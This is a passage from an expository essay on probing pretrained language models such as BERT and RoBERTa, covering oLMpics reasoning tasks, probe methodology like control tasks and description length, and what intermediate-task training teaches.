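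| Always/never | how often a chicken has horns | 20 | 14 | 55 | 56 |
| Multi-hop comparison | whether the first, second or third of three people is the oldest | 33 | 30 | 49 | 52 |
| Property conjunction | which object is both kept at hand and used for writing | 33 | none | 87 | 49 |
| Encyclopedic composition | when the band that a given musician played in first formed | 33 | none | below 54 | 54 |

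Without training, the other four models scored between 50 and 56 on object size. Even the large RoBERTa rated a table, a house and a city as larger than the sun. Its advantage on antonym negation is modest because the baseline also learned most of that task from the examples.

All five models beat chance on taxonomy conjunction, but none scored above 59 per cent after training. When asked what a crow and a horse both are, RoBERTa typically answered "bird". When a wrong answer was closer to one of the two nouns than the right answer was, the models chose it about 80 per cent of the time, apparently disregarding the other noun.

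The models failed most clearly on the always/never task, where RoBERTa scored below chance and the best trained model reached 57 per cent against the baseline's 56. Talmor and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to reporting bias, the tendency of people not to write down what everyone knows, such as that a rhinoceros has no fur. If they are right, text is a poor source for this knowledge and labelled examples might be a better one.

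The property conjunction results are harder to interpret. RoBERTa's MAX was 87, well above the baseline's 49, but its WS was only 49 against the baseline's 39, and removing the language made little difference. Talmor and colleagues could not say whether the model had the ability before fine-tuning.

For encyclopedic composition, oLMpics trained the models in two stages, first on all the single facts, such as which company Bill Gates established, and then on questions that combine two facts. No pretrained model beat the baseline. The first stage was rather like an intermediate task, but supplying the facts was not enough to make the models combine them.

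The multi-hop comparison task uses the same ages that RoBERTa had compared accurately in pairs, but it involves three people, and the answer refers to their order in the sentence. RoBERTa performed at chance. BERT-WWM reached 74 per cent, but only as the training set approached 4,000 examples.

Talmor and colleagues conclude that all the models fail completely on half of the eight tasks. These appear to be always/never, property conjunction and the two composition tasks, although "completely" is too strong for property conjunction. Their closing summary also lists always/never among RoBERTa's successes, which is inconsistent with their scores. They presumably meant age comparison.

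### What a failure shows

Talmor and colleagues stress that success is more informative than failure. A model that does well without fine-tuning has the skill, at least for inputs like those in the test, but one that does badly may have been hindered by the wording. The researchers tried several phrasings of each task and kept the one with the best average zero-shot score across the models, so a different phrasing might have suited a particular model better.

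RoBERTa's successes support the objection, but its 14 per cent on always/never does not prove that an intermediate task would teach it anything new. The learning curves are stronger evidence that RoBERTa lacks the knowledge. After 1,000 labelled examples of always/never, unfamiliar wording should no longer matter much, yet RoBERTa was still level with the baseline. However, the head received only one vector from the top layer, so the model might have encoded the knowledge somewhere else.

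Another approach is to check whether the model moves towards the skill during pretraining. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) pretrained the 12-layer RoBERTa again from scratch and tested about 62 saved versions of it. Probes for grammatical properties made 97 per cent of their total improvement within the first 20 per cent of training. On the oLMpics tasks, by contrast, object comparison stayed at the level of random guessing, and performance on always/never was best before pretraining began. Antonym negation rose quickly, fell, and then began to rise again near the end. The model improved somewhat on taxonomy conjunction and slightly on multi-hop comparison.

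The result fits Talmor and colleagues' scores for the 12-layer RoBERTa, which was also at chance on object size. The evidence supports the objection from probing on grammar, which this model learned early and kept, but gives it little support on reasoning.

### Twenty-nine models in 2022

In *Life after BERT*, Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) repeated the tasks with 29 models from eight families, including GPT-2 and versions of Google's T5 with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Like GPT, GPT-2 cannot see the words after a gap, so they put each candidate word into the sentence and compared the probabilities of the whole sentences.

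Some of the earlier failures disappeared. The largest T5 scored 100 per cent on age comparison and 90 per cent on object size without fine-tuning. But it scored 20 per cent on always/never and 34 per cent on multi-hop comparison, and no model did substantially better on either task than always giving the most common answer would. Larger models did not reliably perform better, except in the T5 family.

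After fine-tuning, the large RoBERTa reached 100 per cent on multi-hop comparison and the large BERT reached 99. In Talmor and colleagues' study, which kept the vectors fixed, the same two models had peaked at 49 and 35. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lialin and colleagues let training change the whole network. On always/never, the best model reached only about 60 per cent after fine-tuning.

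Of the two results, the multi-hop one matters more to the dispute. Labelled training took a model from chance to perfect accuracy, so it must have supplied something that the zero-shot test and the frozen vectors had not shown. That might be a general ability to combine comparisons or a trick that works only for this one sentence pattern, and Lialin and colleagues' scores don't show which.

Lialin and colleagues conclude that existing pretraining methods cannot learn multi-hop comparison or always/never, but their own experiments on wording are a reason for caution. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changed accuracy by more than ten points in 6 per cent of cases. One rewording of the antonym task raised the smallest GPT-2's accuracy from 53 to 60 per cent and lowered the largest's from 61 to 48. Some individual scores are also uncertain. For example, the model BART scores 86 per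 cent on age comparison in the main table but 49 in the appendix.

### The same skills in newer models

Research from 2026 returns to composition, number comparison and negation, with new questions and much larger models.

For composition, the nearest equivalent is a set of chained Wikidata questions, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked a model a chained question only if it had answered each of the single questions correctly. They turned off written reasoning, so the models had to answer at once. The open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of questions that combined two facts from memory, and every question when the facts were in the prompt. When questions combined four facts, accuracy from memory fell to 12 per cent or less.

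These models can give any answer, so their scores are not comparable with RoBERTa's, which come from choosing among three options. But they show the same difficulty that Talmor and colleagues found, where a model has learned both facts and still fails to combine them.

This limit has eased as models have improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, from January 2026, uses questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 60 per cent. For the last two scores, the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, meaningless filler that gives the model more room to compute. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. The limit matters much less in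 ordinary use, where current models can write out the intermediate steps.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests how much text a model needs to learn this skill from pretraining alone. Its simplest task gives three people's birth years, says that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for one of their birth years. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. Only the largest Transformers, the type of network that BERT also uses, reached about 50 per cent, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came with the question. RoBERTa was far smaller and was trained on far less text, so pretraining is unlikely to have given it a general ability of this kind, which leaves room for an intermediate task to teach it.

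Number comparison shows a different gap, between what a probe can recover from a model and what the model answers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked small open models which of two numbers was larger when the notation differed, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, while a linear probe on their internal vectors ranked the same pairs with over 90 per cent accuracy. Probing alone would have suggested that the models had a skill they mostly failed to show.

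In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a word such as "not" into questions that a model had answered correctly. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" should name a city other than Madrid. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, 37 to 71 per cent of the answers stayed the same. The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This test differs from choosing between "not" and "really". Few people would ask questions like the one about Spain, so odd wording may again explain some of the failures.

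More pretraining does not seem to have fixed the trouble with negation, at least in older models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, which tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six benchmarks. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Only instruction tuning reduced the problem.

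## What a probe score measures

A probe is a classifier that learns from labelled examples, so its score reflects what it learned from them as well as what the pretrained model's vectors contain. Recovering a skill with a probe therefore doesn't by itself show that the model already has the skill, although the objection from probing depends on that inference. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed several ways to separate what the probe learned from what the vectors contain, and these gave "encoded" several meanings. Under one meaning, no amount of training can add to what a model encodes about a sentence, while under the others a model can encode a skill to a greater or lesser degree.

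### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn when there is no linguistic pattern to find. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. In the control for part-of-speech tagging, they drew these labels from the 45 real tags at about their real frequencies, so "pushed" might always count as a preposition and "Mary" as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising each word's label.

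They called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the linguistic task minus its accuracy on the control task. They also made a control task for dependencies, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assigned each word a rule, so that it always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probes in this table read the first contextual layer of ELMo.

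| Task | Probe | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear (one table of weights for word pairs) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

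On parts of speech, the linear probe scores 97.2 per cent and the large neural probe 97.3, but the neural probe can also memorise almost all the random labels, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. On dependencies, the neural probe did slightly better on the random rules than on the real ones. The edge probes of Tenney and colleagues are also neural networks, with 256 hidden units, so memorisation may account for part of their high scores.

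Selectivity can also change which vectors look best. A linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6 from its second and 96.3 from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy, the second layer is hardly better than the untrained network. But its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use the identity of the word as a clue to its part of speech, and that this clue is harder to get from the second layer. A probe that does well there has to rely more on what training put into the vectors. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same concern that probes for grammatical categories in general may identify the word and get the category right as a by-product.

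Control tasks rely on the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) checked this on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared a linear probe and a neural probe with a method that has no separate classifier. Instead, learned vectors placed in front of the input steer the frozen model towards predicting the label as if it were the next word. They then repeated the tests with GPT-2's weights reset to random values.

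| Method | Random labels, pretrained GPT-2 | Random labels, reset GPT-2 | Parts of speech, pretrained GPT-2 | Parts of speech, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.5 | 7.7 | 94.3 | 13.1 |
| Neural probe | 69.6 | 45.7 | 94.0 | 47.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 35.8 | 89.6 | 38.8 |

A probe's control score, its accuracy on random labels, depends on the vectors as well as the probe. All three methods scored much lower on these labels with the reset model's vectors than with the pretrained ones. This is probably because pretrained vectors make it easier to tell words apart, which is necessary for memorising each word's label.

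The two checks also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, which should make it the least trustworthy, but it learned almost nothing from the reset model, where always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.6. On the pretrained model, it was the most accurate method on all five tasks that Li and colleagues tried, including semantic roles and coreference. They could not fully explain the pattern, but it supports the objection's claim that the pretrained weights contain grammatical information, because prompting learned so little without them.

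Comparing a model with an untrained copy can also expose a problem that random labels miss. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on an untrained model scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks about numbers. The probes probably learned a value for each number from its token. With shuffled labels, the probes for these tasks stayed below 0.56, so this control alone would have suggested that the vectors contained the answer.

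In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to control tasks for a different reason. They point out that knowing a language involves a great deal of memorising, such as learning what each word means, and selectivity penalises a probe for memorising well. The random labels are also unlike language, since a control task would make "love" always a noun or always a verb. They also deny that there is any difference between a probe that learns the task and a probe that finds the answer in the vectors.

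### Why information cannot settle the dispute

Their reason is that, by the data-processing argument, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's structure as the sentence itself does.

Let z be the role of "John" in a sentence s, drawn from a collection in which he pushes someone half the time and gets pushed the other half. Before we read s, our uncertainty about z, measured by the entropy H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), is one bit. Reading s removes that uncertainty, so s carries I(z; s) = H(z) − H(z | s) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information about z.

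The sentence determines the vectors h, and the vectors determine the sentence as long as different sentences always yield different vectors. The two therefore predict z equally well, so I(z; h) is also one bit. Pimentel and colleagues assume that the vector of every single token is unique to its sentence, in which case the vector of "John" alone contains the whole bit. They argue that two sentences sharing a vector is vanishingly unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors.

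Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of this assumption for models that, like GPT, process text only from left to right. If the starting weights are random in the usual way, then with probability one, different inputs give different vectors at the last token. This holds before training and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. They also compared vectors billions of times across six models and never found two inputs that gave the same vector. Their algorithm recovers the exact input from the vectors of a single layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. The theorem does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions, and deliberate choices such as rounding the weights can break it.

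By this measure, neither an intermediate task nor pretraining adds anything. The objection depends on a pretrained model having the skill and an untrained one lacking it, but this measure does not distinguish the two.

The experiments of Pimentel and colleagues show why actual probes don't measure the information itself. Nobody can compute H(z | h) directly, so they trained a probe and used its average surprisal, −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label. This average can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, so the estimate of the information is at best a lower bound. The most accurate probe therefore gives the best estimate, however complex it is, which is the opposite of what Hewitt and Liang recommend.

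They applied this method to a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and compared its vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For parts of speech in English, BERT's vectors gave 0.16 bits more than fastText's, out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. BERT was ahead in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits behind. Perfect probes could not produce this deficit, because BERT's vector for a word identifies the word and so contains everything that fastText's vector does. The deficit arose because the probes learned from limited data. For dependency labels, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty.

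They concluded that researchers should stop asking how much information vectors contain and instead work out how to measure how easily that information can be extracted. They did not attempt to develop such a measure themselves.

### Information that a limited reader can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to the reader's computational limits. They give the example of an encrypted message, which in the ordinary sense contains full information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. The message is worthless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting it makes the information usable without adding any.

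To define this, they specify a set V of prediction functions that the reader is able to use. H_V(z | h) is the smallest average surprise that any function in V leaves when it predicts z from h, and H_V(z) is the smallest that one can reach without seeing h. The usable information is

I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller sets, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information.

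Grammatical voice is a simple example. Suppose the vector for a noun contained just two numbers: a, which is 1 if the noun comes before the verb, and p, which is 1 if the verb is passive. In "Mary pushed John", Mary comes first and the verb is active, so she is the one who pushes. In "Mary was pushed by John", she also comes first, but the verb is passive, so she is the one who gets pushed. A noun is the agent when exactly one of a and p is 1. The two numbers together determine the role, so the vector contains one full bit about it if all four combinations are equally common. But a linear classifier adds up separate contributions from a and p, and neither number helps predict the role without the other. The classifier minimizes its average surprise by giving each role a probability of one half every time, so the information it can use is zero.

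Suppose a later layer adds a third number, ap, which is 1 only when a and p are both 1. The sum a + p − 2ap is 1 for agents and 0 for patients, so a linear classifier can now read the role without error. The usable information rose from zero to one bit, while the ordinary information stayed at one bit.

The output layer that researchers place on BERT for a task like RTE is a linear classifier of this kind. By this measure, both pretraining and an intermediate task can teach a model a great deal. Whether vectors encode a skill then depends on which classifiers must be able to extract it, and a neural probe may succeed where an output layer fails.

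### How many bits it takes to learn the labels

Usable information assumes that the reader finds the best function in V, however many examples this takes. The number of examples matters a great deal for small target tasks, where intermediate training helps most. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the number of examples needed.

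They imagine two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the model's vectors for n sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without any knowledge of the task, each of K possible labels costs log₂ K bits. In what the researchers call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks, which end at positions t₁, t₂ and so on up to n. She sends the first block at full price. Then she and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make for short messages. They retrain after every block. The total length is

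L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

The figures below are invented to show how the code works. There are 800 sentences and two possible roles for "John", and the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The probabilities are typical values that a probe assigns to the correct label when it reads a model's vectors before and after further training.

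| Labels sent | Probability before | Bits before | Probability after | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 15 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.6 | 147 | 0.95 | 15 |
| 401 to 800 | 0.8 | 129 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Total | | 476 | | 136 |

After training on all 800 labels, the two probes might label new sentences equally accurately, even though sending the labels takes 3.5 times as many bits with the first set of vectors. The online code is closely related to the area under a learning curve, so it measures much the same thing as the weighted average in the oLMpics study.

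Voita and Titov also used the variational code, in which Alice sends the probe and then the labels it fails to predict. A complicated probe takes more bits to send, so this code measures how simple a rule can connect the vectors with the labels. They applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data, with the real tags and with the random ones. The lengths here are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

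| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

In the first layer, accuracy on the real and the random tags differs by less than six points, but the random tags take 5.5 times as many bits to encode. The online code gives a similar ratio, with 96 for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the vectors for words alone, accuracy is higher for the random tags, but the real tags still have shorter codes. The variational method removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. For the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

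They then ran Tenney and colleagues' tasks on ELMo and on a copy with random weights above the word level. For semantic roles, the results for the first layer were:

| Vectors | Accuracy | Online code | Variational code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 81.1 | 381 | 411 |
| Random copy | 84.4 | 365 | 306 |
| Pretrained ELMo | 91.9 | 212 | 228 |

With either code, the labels take far fewer bits to send when the vectors come from the pretrained model. The codes give different results for the random copy. Under the online code, it provides 16 thousand of the 169 thousand bits that the pretrained model saves over words alone, but under the variational code it provides 105 thousand of 183 thousand. The two codes rank the models in the same order but give different distances between them, although Voita and Titov emphasise that their methods agree. Description length can show that one set of vectors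 makes a skill easier to learn, but the size of the difference depends on the code.

This measure is also consistent with the argument about information. On average, no code can be shorter than H(z | h), the uncertainty about z that remains when the vectors h are known. If the vectors already identify the sentence, training cannot lower that limit, but it can bring the length of an actual code closer to it.

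### Vectors as a head start on a task

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, start from the reason people use pretrained vectors, which is to learn tasks from fewer examples. They propose measuring how well the inductive bias that the vectors provide suits a particular task. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen the data.

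They treat the vectors and the probe as one model and calculate its evidence, a quantity from Bayesian statistics. It is the probability that the model would give to the correct labels if one averaged over all the settings of the probe's weights, before any training. If f stands for the probe's outputs, this is

evidence = ∫ p(labels | f) p(f | vectors, type of probe) df.

The evidence is the probability that a probe gives to the correct labels. It is low for a probe that is too simple, because such a probe can hardly produce those labels. It is also low for a probe that could produce any labelling equally well, because 800 sentences with two possible roles each have 2⁸⁰⁰ labellings, which would all get an equal share of the probability. The evidence is highest for the simplest combination of vectors and probe that explains the labels. To compare sets of vectors, Immer and colleagues choose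 the best type of probe for each set, so they don't have to decide in advance whether probes should be linear. The −log₂ of the evidence is a number of bits, and they note that this approach is equivalent to description length when the model is probabilistic.

Across the 28 tasks tested, random vectors never beat pretrained ones, as they sometimes had with ordinary accuracy. BERT was best for dependency labels in all six languages. But fastText beat BERT for tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish, perhaps because it builds word vectors from pieces of words and Turkish words consist of many such pieces. So a model can encode a grammatical property and still be a worse starting point for learning it than a much simpler method.

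Their results for sentence-level tasks matter here because the tasks include MNLI, the most common intermediate task, and RTE, the target that gained most from it. On RTE, the frozen vectors of all the pretrained models, including BERT and RoBERTa, were not much better than random ones. The best probe was always linear, and the researchers suspect that it mostly ignored the vectors and chose the more common label. They averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which may have lost the relevant information, so the models may encode more about entailment than the little a small classifier could extract from these averages.

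Immer and colleagues also see no fundamental difference between a probing task and an ordinary one, since both measure how well the vectors prepare a classifier for the task. If they are right, a probe for semantic roles shows how good a starting point BERT is for labelling semantic roles, but not that BERT has a general skill it can use for RTE.

If encoding is a matter of degree, later training could still improve a skill on which the model already has a high probe score. For example, an intermediate task could leave BERT's F1 on core semantic roles at 94.6 and still greatly reduce the number of examples that the output layer for RTE needs.

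How much an intermediate task could still teach a model depends on the skill. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer made the online code for parts of speech 59 times shorter than a code that uses no probe. The code became 17 times shorter for semantic roles, 4 times for coreference and 3 times for relations. These ratios also reflect how many labels and examples each task has, but they suggest that an intermediate task could hardly make parts of speech any easier to learn and could help more with coreference and relations.

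### Decodable and usable

Each of these measures how well an outside classifier can learn from the vectors, not whether the model itself can use the information in them. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, distinguishes a state that carries information from one whose information the system can exploit. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but someone who could only use it to soak up spilled milk would not be exploiting that information.

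Yetman compares probing to asking someone else to follow the clues in a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow them, you surely can too, but a clever friend's success doesn't show that. By this reasoning, if a small linear probe can read a property from a network's representations, the much larger network could learn to read it too. This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, and it partly supports the objection. But it shows only that the network could learn to use the property, not that it has learned to, and the intermediate task might be what teaches it.

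The gap can open even at the very last step, when the model turns its scores into an answer. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), R is the model's final vector, S the scores it computes from R for each candidate answer, and ẑ the candidate with the highest score. Since each comes from the one before, the data-processing inequality gives

H(z | R) ≤ H(z | S) ≤ H(z | ẑ),

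so the uncertainty about the correct answer z can only grow along the way. Suppose, to put invented numbers on one of the paper's examples, that the first candidate always scores 5. The second scores 1 when the first is correct and 4 when the second is correct. The model always chooses the first candidate, but anyone who looks at the second score knows the right answer. Adding 2 to the second score would make every answer correct. Labelled training could make that adjustment by changing one number in the output layer, and a probe on the final vector would score 100 per cent before and after.

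Similar gaps appear in recent models. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". A linear probe identified who was supposed to leave in all 48 items, while the model itself was right 79 per cent of the time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports properties that a linear classifier can recover but that only weakly influence the model's predictions.

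In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it appropriate to use probes to establish that information is present or to compare how strongly different layers encode it, but not to conclude that the model uses the information. That counts against the objection from probing. However, they also reject inferring from a low probe score that a property is absent, so pretrained RoBERTa's 51.6 per cent on Winograd pronouns does not prove that an intermediate task would have had to teach it the skill from scratch.

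One way to apply this distinction to training is to measure both quantities before and after it. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) does something similar to find traces of the texts a model was trained on. Its first score, D, is how much better a linear probe on a layer predicts the next token than a baseline without access to the layer's vectors. Its second, U, is how much of that information the model uses. Comparing the scores on texts the model was and was not trained on shows whether training made the information easier to decode or made the model use it more. For an intermediate task such as MNLI, the equivalent would be to measure D and U for semantic roles in the same model with and without training on that task. This could detect a rise in U alone, which ordinary probes would miss.

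## Probing models after an intermediate task

If an intermediate task teaches a model a skill, the model should do better on a test of that skill afterwards. Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested this in 2020 by fine-tuning the 24-layer RoBERTa on each of 11 intermediate tasks. They then fine-tuned separate copies of each resulting model on 10 target tasks and on 25 tests of narrower skills, which they called probing tasks. The baseline was RoBERTa without any intermediate task. They ran everything three times, which produced 1,260 scores (35 tasks × 12 starting models × 3 runs).

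### Which intermediate tasks helped

The 11 intermediate tasks and 10 target tasks make 110 pairs. The baseline averaged 78.2 over the 10 target tasks, and the table shows how much each intermediate task changed that average.

| Intermediate task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | answer questions about causes and effects in a blog passage | 25,588 | +2.6 |
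| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible continuation of a story | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | answer questions about everyday knowledge | 9,741 | +1.9 |
| MNLI | judge whether one sentence entails another | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| SciTail | do the same with sentences from science exams | 23,596 | +0.2 |
| SST-2 | judge the sentiment of film reviews | 67,349 | −0.4 |
| QA-SRL | answer questions about who did what to whom | 44,837 | −1.3 |
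| QAMR | answer questions about relations between the words of a sentence | 73,561 | −1.8 |
| QQP | judge whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
| SocialIQA | answer questions about emotions and social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG supertagging | give each word a detailed grammatical tag | 38,015 | −9.9 |

The three best tasks require commonsense reasoning and the fourth requires inference, so Pruksachatkun and colleagues attribute the tasks' success to these abilities. Dataset size doesn't explain the ranking, since QQP has 14 times as many examples as Cosmos QA. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for five of the intermediate tasks and found no consistent effect on the target tasks.

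SocialIQA also tests common sense, yet it lowered the score on all ten targets. Pruksachatkun and colleagues called this surprising but did not explain it. Chang and Lu later re-examined HellaSwag as well.

The gain on a target task seems to depend at least as much on its number of training examples as on its subject, as in the original STILTs experiments. CommonsenseQA, Cosmos QA and ReCoRD all test common sense and have at least 9,700 training examples each, and no intermediate task raised the score on any of them by more than 0.4 points. COPA and the Winograd Schema Challenge also require common sense but have only 400 and 554 examples, and their largest gains were 8.7 and 4.8 points. If the intermediate tasks had taught a general commonsense ability, scores on the larger sets should have risen too, unless their own examples were already enough to teach it.

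A stronger pretrained model also had less to gain from an intermediate task. Without one, RoBERTa averaged 83.5 on RTE, about what BERT-large had reached in 2018 in its best run after training on MNLI. Training on MNLI before RTE raised RoBERTa's score by 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 for BERT.

### What the skill tests measured

Ten of the 25 skill tests are the edge-probing tasks of Tenney and colleagues. Another ten come from SentEval, a 2018 collection of questions about whole sentences, such as how long a sentence is or whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The last five involve judging whether a sentence is acceptable. One is CoLA, and Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) built the other four for *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*. Each of those four targets one feature, such as articles or conjunctions.

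Ordinary probes freeze the model, but Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights on every skill test, just as they did on the targets. A score therefore depends both on what the model encoded at the start and on how well it trained on the test's labels. This makes an unchanged score hard to interpret. With hundreds of thousands of labels for semantic roles, fine-tuning could repair a skill that the intermediate task had damaged, or bring the baseline up to the level of a model whose skill had improved.

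Most scores barely changed. The baseline scored 98.1 on parts of speech and 97.1 on ordinary coreference, and ten of the eleven intermediate tasks, all but QQP, changed the first score by at most 0.1 points and the second by at most 0.6. These tests left little room for improvement, but others left plenty. RoBERTa scored 46.4 on sentence length, 76.1 on the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree and 77.2 on detecting whether a random word had replaced one of the words in a sentence. No intermediate task raised any of these three scores by more than half a point. Every intermediate task lowered the score on CoLA, by between 0.6 and 10.3 points.

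Pruksachatkun and colleagues write in their introduction that MNLI and Cosmos QA improved all the skills they tested. But in their results, MNLI slightly lowered 11 of the 25 scores. It raised scores by more than a point on only six tests: semantic roles, Winograd pronouns and the four small acceptability tests. The large gains from the other intermediate tasks were on the same six tests.

### Gains that look like rescued runs

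The largest and most consistent gain is on semantic roles. The baseline scored 61.9, and the score was about 31 points higher after intermediate training on MNLI, HellaSwag, SciTail, QA-SRL, CCG or SST-2. Read literally, this would mean that intermediate training taught RoBERTa a great deal about who did what to whom.

The baseline looks suspiciously low, however. RoBERTa scores only 61.9 with all its weights free to adapt, while a small probe on the frozen large BERT scores 92.3 on the same task. It is also suspicious that intermediate training on the sentiment of film reviews added 31.9 points, slightly more than QA-SRL, a task built from semantic roles.

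A single failed run would explain both. A run that fails to train may answer "no" for every possible role, which is nearly always right but gives an F1 score of 0. If RoBERTa normally scores 93 and one of the three baseline runs failed this way, the average would be (93 + 93 + 0) / 3 = 62. The intermediate task would then have raised the average by 31 points by making the third run train properly, without improving the other two.

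This is an inference, because Pruksachatkun and colleagues published averages and not the scores of single runs, but they do report a number of degenerate runs on this task. The same arithmetic closely fits the scores on a SentEval test in which the model has to say which of 1,000 words appears in a sentence. The baseline scored 99.8, and the score after SocialIQA was 66.5, two-thirds of that.

After intermediate training on Cosmos QA and QAMR, the score for semantic roles rose by only about 12 points, to 74. That would fit two good runs and a third that scored about 36, the score a run would get by giving every link the same role if that role was correct 36 per cent of the time.

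The other five tests with large gains pass the same check. Half of the Winograd pronoun pairs match, so a run that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 66.7, which is exactly the score RoBERTa got after QQP. The acceptability tests have two equally common labels, so a failed run should score about 50. The next table shows what the baseline average would be if RoBERTa's true level were its best score after any intermediate task and a given number of baseline runs had failed.

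| Skill test | Best score after an intermediate task | Assumed failed baseline runs | Average that would result | Actual baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 93.8 | 1 of 3, at 0 | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| Winograd pronouns | 90.0 | 1 of 3, at 66.7 | 82.2 | 81.4 |
| Question words ("who", "why") | 98.3 | 2 of 3, at 50 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| Articles ("the", "a") | 93.6 | 3 of 3, at 50 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
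| Conjunctions ("and", "but") | 79.8 | 3 of 3, at 50 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Sentence boundaries | 98.6 | 1 of 3, at 50 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

The fit is close, though the number of failures in each row is chosen to match. Pruksachatkun and colleagues reach the same view of the four acceptability tests. They say that runs on these very small datasets often failed to beat chance, mostly in the baseline, and call the resulting gains only "ostensibly positive". They don't say this of the gain on semantic roles.

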